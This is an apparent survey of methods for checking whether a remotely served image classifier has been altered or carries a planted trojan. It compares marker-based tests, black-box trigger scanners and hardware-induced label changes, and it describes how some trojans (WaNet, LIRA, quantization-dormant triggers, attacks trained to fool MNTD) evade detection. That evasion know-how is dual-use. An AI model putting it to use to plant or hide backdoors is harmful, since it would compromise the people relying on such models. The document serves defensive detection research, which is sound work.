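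With K = 2, detection was slightly worse on adversarially trained networks than on normally trained ones, and finding a marker took slightly longer. SDBF remained effective with larger K. Bai and colleagues suggest that adversarial training smooths the boundary between a picture's true class and the wrong class an attack targets, and has less effect where three or more classes meet. This is plausible because the altered pictures used in training usually lie between two classes. But a point where several classes meet also lies on the boundary between each pair of them, so some of the smoothing could affect it too. Bai and colleagues leave the question to future work.

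## How well the methods work on large image models

The digit classifiers in the 2019 comparison had between 0.2 and 0.7 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Le Merrer and Trédan repeated part of that comparison on five much larger public networks: MobileNet (4 million parameters), DenseNet121 (8 million), ResNet50 (26 million), VGG16 (138 million) and VGG19 (144 million). They sent these networks 224-by-224-pixel photographs of faces.

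The tests on large image models covered only one modification, flooring, and one of the marker methods, WGHT, which picks real photographs whose labels change when the tester slightly alters a copy of the network. Each network received 100 WGHT markers and 100 ordinary photographs as the flooring threshold was raised in steps, and the results were averaged over three runs.

WGHT's markers changed label more often than ordinary photographs at every threshold where either did. The largest gap was 15-fold, for VGG19 at a threshold of 0.001. When triggering ratios are small, a gap of that size means detecting the change takes about one-fifteenth as many queries. Only WGHT's markers revealed the change at the second-lowest threshold, and neither they nor the photographs did at the lowest, 0.00001.

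Flooring at 0.00001 barely changes a network. If VGG16's weights were spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, this threshold would set the smallest 0.02% of them to zero and save the provider the same share of storage. By the q³ᐟ² estimate used for the digit networks, a neuron's sum would change by about three millionths of its usual size. Le Merrer and Trédan give no accuracy figures for the floored networks, so we can't tell whether flooring at the thresholds WGHT did detect would have mattered to users.

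The choice of photographs also limits the result. They came from the test set of VGGFace2, whose 500 people are not among the 8,631 in its training set. A network shown an unfamiliar person returns whichever class fits best, probably with a smaller lead than for a familiar face. If so, these ordinary photographs would change label more easily than the pictures a service normally receives. The networks may not have been trained on faces at all, because their reported parameter counts fit versions with 1,000 output classes, whereas a ResNet50 with 8,631 outputs would have about 41 million parameters. But Le Merrer and Trédan may have taken the counts from a general description of each network.

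### Detection rates on ImageNet

In 2024, Bai and colleagues tested IBSF with DenseNet121 on the standard version of ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the same six kinds of tampering as on small pictures, again with ten tampered models of each kind. They report that five markers detected all the tampering when more than six classes tied. They also tried ties among 100 and 500 classes.

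Bai and colleagues report that, with a single marker on ImageNet, IBSF's detection rate for the targeted attack was 47% above *PublicCheck*'s, a smaller lead than on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. The lead may be smaller because, with 1,000 classes, an input that ties two classes often gives others nearly the same score. *PublicCheck*'s markers would then get some of the benefit of a larger tie without being designed for it. Bai and colleagues say the 47% is for ties among ten classes, but ten isn't among the values they list for ImageNet, so the figure may be for a different number of tied classes.

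A year later, Bai and colleagues compared single markers on ImageNet again, this time with SDBF, which looks for ties between large scores. The table shows eight of the nine kinds of tampering they tried.

| Tampering | PublicCheck | IBSF, 10 classes | SDBF, 2 classes | SDBF, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of the last layer | 42.5% | 88.7% | 62.1% | 91.4% |
| Online learning (continued training on new data) | 55.9% | 90.5% | 73.9% | 93.5% |
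| Unlearning | 59.4% | 89.2% | 76.4% | 93.9% |
| Pruning | 79.6% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Trojan | 82.4% | 91.2% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Different architecture | 84.5% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 96.1% |
| Quantization | 88.3% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Flipped bits | 92.8% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 94.2% |

With ten tied classes, SDBF beats IBSF by less than five points in every row. If the markers miss independently, 99% detection takes two SDBF markers in each row and two or three IBSF markers. The number of tied classes matters more than the choice of method. Raising it from two to ten adds 29 points to SDBF's detection rate for light fine-tuning. The rates for ten classes are close to 90%, the rate expected if tampering were equally likely to put any of the ten on top.

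Flipped bits are easy to detect because the damaged network could no longer classify anything properly. Ordinary photographs would have exposed it too.

About one in six of *PublicCheck*'s markers kept its label even when the whole network was replaced with a different architecture. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to agree on which classes a picture resembles, so when a marker lies near the border between two of those classes, the replacement has a fair chance of choosing the recorded one.

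### What a marker costs to make

Bai and colleagues also timed three methods on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The table gives the seconds each method needed to make one marker.

| Network and pictures | Parameters | IBSF | PublicCheck | Sensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 23.5 million | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 25.6 million | 3.9 | 17.1 | 141.4 |
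| ResNet152, ImageNet | 58.2 million | 4.8 | 17.2 | 152.4 |
| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | 306.5 million | 8.4 | 18.1 | 193.2 |

ViT-L-32, the largest network in the researchers' timings, is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into square patches and computes how they relate to one another. The researchers made markers for it but report only how long this took, not how many of the markers change label when somebody tampers with the network.

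Larger pictures slow the search for sensitive samples more than larger networks do. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures, and a sensitive sample for ResNet50 takes 38 times as long to make. ViT-L-32 has 12 times as many parameters as ResNet50, but a sensitive sample for it takes only 37% longer.

Generating 1,000 markers for ViT-L-32 would take a little over two hours with IBSF and 54 hours with sensitive samples. In their detection tests, Bai and colleagues kept only the ten sensitive samples out of every 100 that together activated the most neurons. If the figure of 193 seconds per sample doesn't already include the time spent on discarded samples, a pool of 1,000 would take 22 days. Most owners need far fewer markers, and generating 100 candidates to keep ten would take about five hours. The owner has to do this only once for each approved version of the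 model.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. For ViT-L-32, IBSF uses 3.4 gigabytes and sensitive samples use 14.2. These measurements don't include MiSentry, which trains its markers on a collection of tampered copies. Twelve copies of ViT-L-32, at 32 bits per weight, would fill about 15 gigabytes before the search began. An owner could load them one at a time, but the search would be slower.

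### Five methods on nine networks

IBSF and SDBF did best in tests run by their developers. In 2026, Hoque and colleagues compared five methods, none of them their own, using the same procedure for each. They combined ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 (a small network for phones) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters) with each of three datasets, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and ImageNet, which gave nine networks.

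For each of the nine networks, they made five versions with each of six kinds of modification, or 270 in total. They then generated 500 markers with each method, took 500 ordinary images, and counted how often a modified version changed an input's label. Each rate for one kind of modification is therefore based on 22,500 answers, from 500 inputs to each of 45 modified networks.

They made some of the changes as small as they could:

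- For last-layer fine-tuning, they trained only the final layer, at a very low learning rate, and stopped as soon as the label of one image in a check set changed, or after 5,000 steps.
- For the targeted change, they picked one correctly classified picture and moved it to the nearest wrong class. They adjusted only the weights belonging to those two classes and tried to preserve every other answer.
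- For flipped bits, they changed at most five bits in an 8-bit version of the network, preferring those that altered the fewest labels in a check set.

The other three kinds of tampering were coarser. For the trojan, the researchers added a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard to a tenth of the training pictures and retrained the whole network. They aimed for the trigger to work 90% of the time and for accuracy to fall by no more than three points. For quantization, they reduced the weights to 8, 7, 6, 5 or 4 bits, and for pruning, they removed 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights.

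The table shows how often a single input changed label.

| Modification | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | Sensitive samples | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 21.4% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Targeted change | 19.0% | 13.2% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| Flipped bits | 48.0% | 47.2% | 25.7% | 10.0% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| Trojan | 79.4% | 76.3% | 49.8% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 6.4% |
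| Pruning | 62.0% | 61.4% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Quantization | 66.4% | 61.0% | 51.7% | 43.0% | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Average | 49.4% | 45.8% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 13.0% | 7.1% |

SDBF ranks first in every row, and IBSF is close behind in most of them. In the SDBF experiments on ImageNet, these two methods also rank highest and sensitive samples rank lowest, so results from two research groups agree on both ends of the ranking. They differ on the order of MiSentry and *PublicCheck*.

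Detection rates differ widely between studies. In the SDBF experiments, a single IBSF marker with ten tied classes detected light fine-tuning of the last layer 88.7% of the time. Hoque and colleagues measured 15.5%, although both groups used a learning rate of 0.00001. They ran the official IBSF code, so a reimplementation error can't explain the drop. The difference is probably due to the length of fine-tuning, since Hoque and colleagues stopped at the first changed label. Their average also includes the two smaller image datasets. "Light fine-tuning" covers changes of very different sizes, and a detection rate for one doesn't apply to the others.

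Hoque and colleagues had to write their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry. MiSentry's rate for last-layer fine-tuning is 0.5%, compared with 84.9% in the SDBF experiments. Their version of MiSentry learned from 12 modified copies of each network, and a different collection might have produced better markers. It also kept each marker's uncertainty within the range for ordinary images, to make the markers hard to recognise. An image at which ten classes tie would usually fall outside that range, so this rule loses much of the sensitivity that IBSF and SDBF get from ties.

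The rate for flipped bits also needs some caution, because Hoque and colleagues flipped the bits in a network they had already rounded to 8 bits. If they compared its labels with those of the unrounded original, the rounding caused some of the label changes.

### Sensitive samples that became less sensitive

Sensitive samples changed label less often than ordinary images under four of the six modifications: last-layer fine-tuning, flipped bits, quantization and pruning. Last-layer fine-tuning changed only two or three of the 22,500 answers on sensitive samples, compared with about 54 on ordinary images. The search that produced the sensitive samples started from ordinary images and made them worse at detecting these modifications.

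The likely reason is the quantity that the search maximises. Hoque and colleagues adapted the published code for sensitive samples, and describe it as maximising the gradient of log-probabilities with respect to the last layer's weights. In the stop-sign classifier that reads a single number x, the gradient of the probability was p(1 − p)x, and the factor p(1 − p) pulled the search towards the boundary at x = 2. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)x, which lacks the factor p and is largest near x = 1.6. There the classifier gives a 69% probability that the picture does not show a stop sign, and the weight would have to rise from 2 to 2.5 to change the label. A search of this kind can therefore move a picture away from the boundary while making its log-probability more sensitive to the weights.

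The exception is the targeted change, on which sensitive samples did about as well as SDBF. Markers with large activations in the last hidden layer react strongly to large changes in the weights of one or two classes, even if those classes had scored noticeably lower than the top class.

The targeted change is hard for IBSF and SDBF to detect because it alters the scores of only two classes, which may not be among the nearly tied ones. If the ten tied classes were chosen at random, the chance that they included at least one of the two would be 42% for the 43 traffic-sign classes, 19% for CIFAR-100 and 2% for ImageNet. These average 21%, slightly above SDBF's measured 19.0%. By this reasoning, the rate on ImageNet alone could be much lower than the average. Hoque and colleagues' table of label changes combines all nine networks, so it doesn't give separate rates for ImageNet or the vision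 transformer.

### How many queries the rates imply

The formula for independent markers turns these rates into the smallest number of queries that gives 99% detection.

| Modification | SDBF markers | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 20 | 1,917 |
| Targeted change | 22 | 534 |
| Flipped bits | 8 | 196 |
| Trojan | 3 | 70 |
| Pruning | 5 | 38 |
| Quantization | 5 | 20 |

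Markers save the most queries when the change to the network is smallest. To detect last-layer fine-tuning, SDBF needs about a hundredth as many queries as ordinary images do, but to detect quantization it needs a quarter as many. An owner worried only that the provider might round the weights coarsely could skip the markers and send a few dozen ordinary images.

These numbers are too low for an owner who wants 99% detection across each kind of change. Each rate is an average over five versions of nine networks, and the formula gives too few images whenever the rate varies between them. Suppose that quantizing one network to 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits changed the labels of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 60% of ordinary images. The average would be 20.8%, close to the measured 21.1%. But 20 random images would detect the 8-bit version only 18% of the time, the 7-bit version 46% of the time, and all five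 versions 70% of the time on average. To detect the 8-bit version 99% of the time, the owner would need 459 images. Providers are also most likely to use the 8-bit version, because it needs half the memory of 16-bit weights and barely affects accuracy.

The same applies to the SDBF column. If a single SDBF marker detected the targeted change 42% of the time on traffic signs and 2% of the time on ImageNet, then 22 markers would be enough for traffic signs but would catch the change on ImageNet only about 36% of the time. The numbers also assume that the provider answers markers the same way as any other query.

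### Choosing ordinary photographs with care

Detecting last-layer fine-tuning takes 1,917 ordinary images when they are drawn at random, but a tester who chooses the images can use far fewer. In *FBI*, Thibault Maho, Teddy Furon and Erwan Le Merrer worked with 35 ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 modified versions of them. They discarded any version that lost more than 15% of the original's accuracy.

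To test whether a service runs the exact original, they record the labels that the original and all its modified versions give to a large collection of photographs. They pick the photograph on which the fewest modified versions agree with the original. They then set aside the versions that label it differently from the original and use the remaining versions to choose the next photograph in the same way. This resembles WGHT but uses real modifications instead of random changes to the weights.

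They compared this method with 20 sensitive samples for each original. The table shows how often each test failed to detect a change to the network. For sensitive samples, it shows the better result from two settings, which let each pixel change by up to 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Modification | 20 sensitive samples | 2 chosen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 1.8% | 0% |
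| Fine-tuning all layers | 18.1% | 0% |
| Pruning all layers | 10.0% | 0% |
| Pruning the last layer | 21.4% | 16.9% |
| Removing whole filters | 48.5% | 0% |
| Half precision | 97.1% | 0% |

Half precision stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which changes it by at most about 0.05%. Testing with sensitive samples failed to detect this change for at least 34 of the 35 classifiers, while testing with two photographs detected it every time. If half precision changed the label of one photograph in 2,000, a tester choosing photographs at random would need about 9,200 to detect it 99% of the time. But a tester who had compared the two versions on 20,000 photographs would have found about ten whose labels change, and would need to send only one of them.

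The comparison favours the photographs, because the tester chose them using the same modified versions that the test then had to detect, while the sensitive samples were made without any knowledge of those versions. *FBI* doesn't measure how well the two photographs would detect a modification the tester hadn't prepared for, and they may well miss one, since they were chosen to cover a known list. The result is most useful to an owner who suspects a particular change, such as a switch to a cheaper 16-bit or 8-bit version, and can make that version themselves.

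The method also needs a classifier that makes mistakes. The classifiers in *FBI* label roughly 70% to 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so many ordinary photographs lie near a boundary. Maho and colleagues say their approach can't handle a classifier with almost perfect accuracy.

Pruning the last layer was the only change that tests with two photographs sometimes failed to detect, and this happened for five of the 35 classifiers. Maho and colleagues explain that such pruning hardly alters the network's answers. Hoque and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning only the last layer changed the labels of ordinary images least often. Both changes leave the features that the network extracts from a picture intact and only adjust how it weighs them.

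### Finding out what the provider is running

When a label has changed, the provider may have pruned the model or replaced it with another network. Ordinary photographs can help to tell these cases apart. Maho and colleagues compare two models by recording, for each photograph, whether each of them gives the correct label. They then calculate

D = 1 − I / min(H₁, H₂)

Here H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two lists of right and wrong answers, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one list from the other. D is 0 for identical lists and 1 for unrelated ones. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, both models are right on 45, both are wrong on 45, and each is right on five that the other gets wrong. Each list then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. D is therefore 0.47, even though the models disagree on only a tenth of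 the photographs.

The methods work best on difficult photographs, because all competent models give the same answers to easy ones. They were tested on recognising modified versions of a given classifier while wrongly accepting 5% of unrelated models. With 100 photographs drawn at random, they recognised 79.4% of the modified versions. This rose to 91.1% when 70 of the 100 were photographs that the original classifier gets wrong, and to 95.2% with photographs on which many known models disagree.

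Identifying the original model from a list is harder. With 500 photographs, the method picked the right one 91.8% of the time. In nearly all the remaining cases it gave no answer, because of a strict limit on how large D could be.

The researchers also tried to identify how a model had been modified once they knew the original, choosing among three kinds of pruning and three ways of altering the picture before classification. They were right 76.1% of the time with 100 photographs and 82.5% with 500, compared with 17% for random guessing. Most errors involved versions that differ little from the original. An owner could therefore start with a few markers and send several hundred photographs only after a label has changed, to find out whether the provider has altered the model or replaced it.

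## Finding a trojan without a copy of the original model

A hospital that buys a finished classifier from a vendor has no original to compare it with and no recorded answers. An owner who paid another company to train the model has a copy, but if that company planted a trojan, the copy contains it too, so every marker will match.

Without a trustworthy record of the original model's answers, the tester can't see that a label has changed. A model that labels a picture "wolf" may have answered "husky" before somebody rounded its weights. A quantized, pruned or honestly fine-tuned model is still a normal classifier, perhaps slightly worse than the one it replaced, so its labels alone don't reveal the change. But a trojan makes the model do something that normal classifiers rarely do, so the tester can search for that behaviour.

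Some buyers can have two providers each train a model for the same task. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns to which two such models react differently. But the method compares the models' internal features and then fine-tunes the models, and a customer who can only send queries can't do either.

### One small pattern for every picture

Most scans assume that a small pattern can make a trojaned model assign almost any picture to one class, and that clean models rarely have such a pattern. To make a clean classifier label every traffic sign "stop", someone would normally have to paint most of a stop sign over each picture. In a trojaned classifier a few pixels are enough, because the attacker wanted a trigger that nobody would notice and trained the model to respond to it.

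A scan stamps a candidate pattern on a clean picture x like this:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The mask m is 1 for each pixel that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the pattern's colours. For each class, the tester looks for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign nearly all clean pictures to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that class is probably the trojan's target.

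Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method on which later scans build, finds these patterns by following the network's gradients, so it needs the weights. It judges what counts as "much smaller" by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the pattern sizes from their own median. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, ran it on a trojaned CIFAR-10 classifier. The pattern for the target class had a size of 215.6, the median over all classes was 282.1, and the median absolute deviation was 15.4. Multiplying the deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so the target class lies

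(282.1 − 215.6) / (1.4826 × 15.4) ≈ 2.9

units below the median. Pandey and Ye raise the alarm at 2. That is a low bar, because if the sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each class would fall that far below the median about 2.3% of the time, and at least one of ten classes would do so in about a fifth of clean models.

### Searching with probabilities

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, replaced the gradients with queries. Their method, B3D, requires the service to return the probability of every class. For each pixel, it stores the probability q that the pixel belongs to the pattern, along with a colour. At each step it draws 50 random masks from these probabilities, stamps them on a batch of clean pictures and computes a loss F for each mask. The loss is low if the model gives the target class a high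 probability and the mask is small. The slope of the loss with respect to the mask is then roughly

(1/k) Σⱼ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − q)

where k is the number of masks. Suppose q is 0.5 for some pixel. Each mask that includes the pixel then adds its loss to the sum, and each mask without it subtracts its loss. If half the masks include the pixel and have an average loss of 1.2, while the others average 2.0, the result is −0.4. Including the pixel lowers the loss, so the search raises q. Another 50 draws adjust the colours in a similar way.

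If the tester has no clean pictures, B3D can start from random images and alter them until the model assigns an equal number to each class. Otherwise, if the model already put nearly all the images in one class, a tiny pattern added to them would seem to be the cause.

Dong and colleagues trained hundreds of clean and trojaned models. B3D classified 97.5% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, 100% on traffic signs and 96.0% on ImageNet. With synthetic images, the ImageNet figure fell only to 95.5%. Neural Cleanse, with full access to the weights, scored 95%, 100% and 96% on the same three datasets. Missed trojans and false alarms both count as errors in these figures. B3D needs many queries. With batches of 32 pictures, for example, its 100 draws would take 3,200 queries per step, and it has to repeat the search for every class.

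### Searching with labels alone

Most random patterns don't change any label, so a tester who sees only labels can't tell which of two failed patterns came closer to working. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, solve this by starting at the decision boundary. To test a class, they blend a clean picture from another class with one from the class under test, and adjust the proportions until the label is about to flip. They then add 200 samples of faint noise, one at a time, and record each label. Noise that tips the picture into the tested class counts as +1 and all other noise as −1. They average the noise samples, weighted by these numbers, to find which pixels to change. Repeating this gives the smallest total pixel change that moves the picture into the tested class.

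In a trojaned model, much of this change tends to fall on the few pixels where the trigger would be. Guo and colleagues prove this for two simpler kinds of model in the limit of very many poisoned training pictures, but rely on experiments for deep networks. In one trojaned CIFAR-10 network, they measured the highest peak in each change. For the trojan's target class, 53% of the peaks were higher than any peak for the clean classes. Testing one picture would therefore miss the trojan 47% of the time. If the pictures are independent, all six tests on six pictures would miss it only about 1% of the time (0.47⁶).

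The full method uses 40 clean pictures per class. For each class it tests, it takes the highest peak among the pictures from each of the other classes, adds these peaks, and raises the alarm if the total is more than four units from the median. Guo and colleagues tested it on 240 trojaned and 240 clean models for each dataset. They counted a trojaned model as identified only if the method named the right class and no other.

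| Pictures | Trojaned models identified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 2.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 96.7% | 0.8% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 4.6% is a problem if trojans are rare. If one in a hundred CIFAR-10 classifiers had a trojan, scanning 10,000 of them would correctly flag about 92 and wrongly flag about 455, so five out of six alarms would be false. Comparing a classifier's labels with those of the original model largely avoids this problem.

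Scanning also takes far more queries than comparing labels. For each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, AEVA starts a search from 40 pictures in each of the other nine, which makes 3,600 searches. Each step of a search needs an estimate that takes 200 queries, so moving every search forward by one step takes 720,000 queries, or 318 million with 200 classes.

### Starting from known kinds of trigger

B3D and AEVA were designed for small patches. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) also searches for colour filters, slight warps and faint patterns blended over the whole picture. The tester chooses a template for each kind, and the search fills in the details using 32 clean pictures.

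Each candidate trigger gets a score, which is the average over the stamped pictures of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here δ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ sets how sharply the score changes with δ. A trigger that raises the target class's probability from 5% to 20% may not change any labels, but it raises the score, which shows that the search is getting closer.

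The search is a form of simulated annealing. At each step it makes a small change to the trigger, such as moving a patch or recolouring a pixel, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger. After 10,000 steps, Popovic and colleagues flag the model if the best trigger scores above 95%.

As printed, the formula can't produce such a score, because δ lies between −1 and 1, which limits the score to 65% at their recommended λ of 0.6. They probably calculated δ from logits, which can differ by much more than 1. Unless the service rounds small probabilities to zero, a tester can recover these differences from probabilities, because ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals the difference between logits i and j.

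The table shows the share of trojaned models DeBackdoor detected, followed by the share of clean models it flagged. Some trojans affect pictures of every class, and others affect only pictures of one chosen class.

| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, every class | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Blended, every class | 100% / 0% | 90% / 4% | 98% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
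| Filter, every class | 97% / 2% | 100% / 0% | 96% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| Patch, one class | 100% / 0% | 88% / 4% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% |
| Blended, one class | 97% / 2% | 97% / 4% | 76% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Filter, one class | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 74% / 4% | 100% / 0% |

Neural Cleanse found only 7% of the CIFAR-10 trojans that use a patch on one class, although it had access to the weights. On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, DeBackdoor also did better than B3D, AEVA and all 39 competition entries. The developers ran these tests themselves, mostly with triggers for which the tester had a suitable template. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which may miss an attack that isn't yet on its list.

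With 32 pictures and 10,000 steps, DeBackdoor needs 320,000 queries per class. This took about a minute on the researchers' own graphics card. Testing ten classes through a cloud service that classifies 100 pictures per second would take nearly nine hours, and the provider would see 3.2 million pictures with strange patterns on them. Testing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 320 million queries.

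### Label maps and trained detectors

Model X-ray doesn't search for a trigger. It maps the labels on a plane through three clean pictures x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose points have the form

x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

Each point on the map is a picture, and the point where a and b are both one third is an equal blend of all three original pictures. The tester sends a grid of these pictures to the model and colours each point by the label it returns. If one class takes up far more of the map than expected, it may be a trojan's target. The method needs only the model's labels. A grid of 50 by 50 points takes 2,500 queries, so a hundred maps would take 250,000, which is still fewer than DeBackdoor needs to search one class.

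The link to the trojan is less direct, however, because blends of clean pictures don't contain the trigger. The map can reveal the trojan only if planting it also changed how the model labels these blends. Clean classifiers may also favour certain classes for blurred mixtures, so the tester needs maps from clean models trained for a similar task to judge whether a class takes up too much of the map.

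*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced MNTD, which trains a second classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones by their answers to a set of query pictures. The training examples include models with many different trojans, and the query pictures are adjusted together with the classifier. This adjustment relies on small changes in the models' outputs, so it works better with probabilities than with labels alone. Most of the work comes before the test, because the tester must train many models and needs enough pictures to do so. Scanning a suspect model then requires only its answers to the fixed set of queries.

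An attacker who knows the second classifier can train a trojaned model to fool it. To counter this, the researchers pick part of the detector at random when the test runs and retrain the rest to fit. Against attackers who knew the system, this version ranked a trojaned model above a clean one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a 2025 comparison, Popovic and colleagues found that MNTD did worse than DeBackdoor on the competition models. They attribute this to MNTD's training examples, which didn't resemble the competition's trojans closely enough.

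### Trojans that don't fit the premise

Some attackers use a different trigger for each picture, so there may be no single pattern to find. WaNet, for example, bends each picture slightly, which changes different pixels in each one. Popovic and colleagues found that AEVA did little better than guessing against WaNet, and B3D did better than guessing only on MNIST. DeBackdoor separated trojaned models from clean ones perfectly, because WaNet bends every picture along the same fixed grid and DeBackdoor searches for that grid. But its search template used the same range of grid sizes as the original WaNet work, so this result doesn't show how well the search would find a new kind of distortion.

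LIRA, another attack, uses a network to generate faint noise for each picture. DeBackdoor has no template for that network, but it found fixed noise patterns that also worked on many pictures, apparently as a by-product of planting the trojan. The average score of these patterns was 59% to 99% on trojaned models and 10% to 16% on clean ones. A threshold between those ranges would separate the averages, but the standard threshold of 95% would miss many of the trojans. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering it when the template only approximates the attack, but a tester with a single model and an unknown attack can't tell when that is the case.

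Trojans with several target classes are harder to detect with methods that look for one unusual class. If half the classes have a small trigger, none stands out. AEVA still identified at least 78.3% of trojaned CIFAR-10 models when fewer than three of the ten classes were targets, but it became unreliable beyond that. DeBackdoor compares each class with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't need clean classes for comparison. But if the trojan sends each class to a different target, the tester has to search every ordered pair of classes, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of traffic signs.

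Large triggers are also hard to find. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA worked only for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, which is just under 5% of the picture. Guo and colleagues argue that larger ones are too conspicuous to be practical. But people often don't look at the pictures that a deployed model receives, and the trigger for the trojaned face-recognition model that kept its full accuracy was a stamp covering 10% of the picture.

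Allowing larger patterns in the search creates the opposite problem, because a large enough pattern works on clean models too. Some triggers in the competition covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28 by 28 MNIST image, which is enough to change the digit it shows. DeBackdoor found patterns that turned almost anything into an 8, even on clean models, and whenever it guessed the wrong target class on that dataset, it guessed 8. On three of the four competition datasets, the patterns it found for clean models tended to produce one particular class.

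Popovic and colleagues argue that such a pattern is a weakness whether or not anyone planted it. That is reasonable for a buyer deciding whether to use the model in a car, but a pattern nobody planted is a false alarm for someone trying to establish whether a provider tampered with the model. An ownership watermark that works through a trigger can also set off the scan.

### Scanning a quantized model

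Many services run quantized models, so a scan also has to work on those. Pandey and Ye planted a trojan in a CIFAR-10 classifier and a traffic-sign classifier and tried five defences on each. At full precision, two of the ten tests detected the trojan. After 8-bit quantization, none did, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

Of the five defences, only STRIP uses just the model's outputs. It blends incoming pictures with others and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously certain. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, and the other three use the network's internal activity. Both successful detections came from Neural Cleanse, so the fall from 20% to 0% gives no information about scans that use only queries.

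The failures at full precision may be due to the set-up, which gives each defence only the model and clean pictures. STRIP is meant to catch pictures that contain a trigger, and Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned pictures in the training data. All three may have had nothing to find in the clean pictures.

In the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse produced patterns of the same size, 27.9, for every class listed. The software is a likelier cause than the one Pandey and Ye give, which is that rounding the weights leaves flat regions where gradients give little guidance. They used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which converts fully connected layers but not the convolutions that make up nearly all of their network. Accuracy and the trojan's success rate changed by less than a tenth of a point, which fits a network that stayed almost entirely at 32 bits. The converted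 layer also doesn't pass gradients back, so Neural Cleanse could shrink its patterns but had no gradients to indicate whether they still worked.

If that is what happened, B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor should work much better on 8-bit models, since they rely on the model's answers and the trigger still produces the same answers. Pandey and Ye didn't test any of them. In their 4-bit tests, which don't have the gradient problem, Neural Cleanse still found the trojan in the traffic-sign model but missed it in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had dropped from 90.8% to 52.7%, a loss few customers would accept.

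Pandey and Ye advise scanning a model before quantizing it, which a customer who can only query a finished service can't do. A buyer who can scan the model before quantizing it should also scan the quantized version, because attackers can build trojans that stay dormant until somebody quantizes the model.

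## When a label changes although nobody tampered

Le Merrer and Trédan, like He and colleagues, rule out false alarms by assuming that the same weights always give the same label to the same input. He and colleagues had little chance to see this assumption fail, because they ran their experiments on one server with one graphics card. An owner usually records the labels on one machine and later queries another, which may have a different processor, software or program for opening image files.

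An untampered network nearly always gives an ordinary picture the same label on different machines. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) examines how the results of one model vary between machines. In slides for the study, two Intel processors label a picture "shirt" with a probability of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gives 0.98742346, a difference far too small to change the label. But for a picture altered until two classes nearly tie, the Intel processors return "shirt" and the AMD processor returns "coat". Markers are much more like the altered picture than the ordinary one, so their labels can also change between machines without tampering.

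### Where the differences come from

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that keeps one significant digit and calculates 7 + 4 − 5. If it starts with 7 + 4, it rounds 11 to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. If it starts with 4 − 5, it gets −1, and adding 7 gives the correct answer, 6.

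The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, but the effect remains. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) had two Nvidia graphics cards add up the squares of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01. The exact total is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two cards group the additions differently.

Convolutional networks add another source of variation. Software can slide each filter over the picture directly, or transform the picture and the filter first to reduce the number of multiplications. These methods agree in exact arithmetic but round at different points. On a graphics card, TensorFlow times each method once, just before the first query, and picks the fastest for each layer, so a brief load on the machine can change the choice. In 33 runs of one network on the same picture and the same card, Schlögl and colleagues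 saw six combinations of methods and four different outputs.

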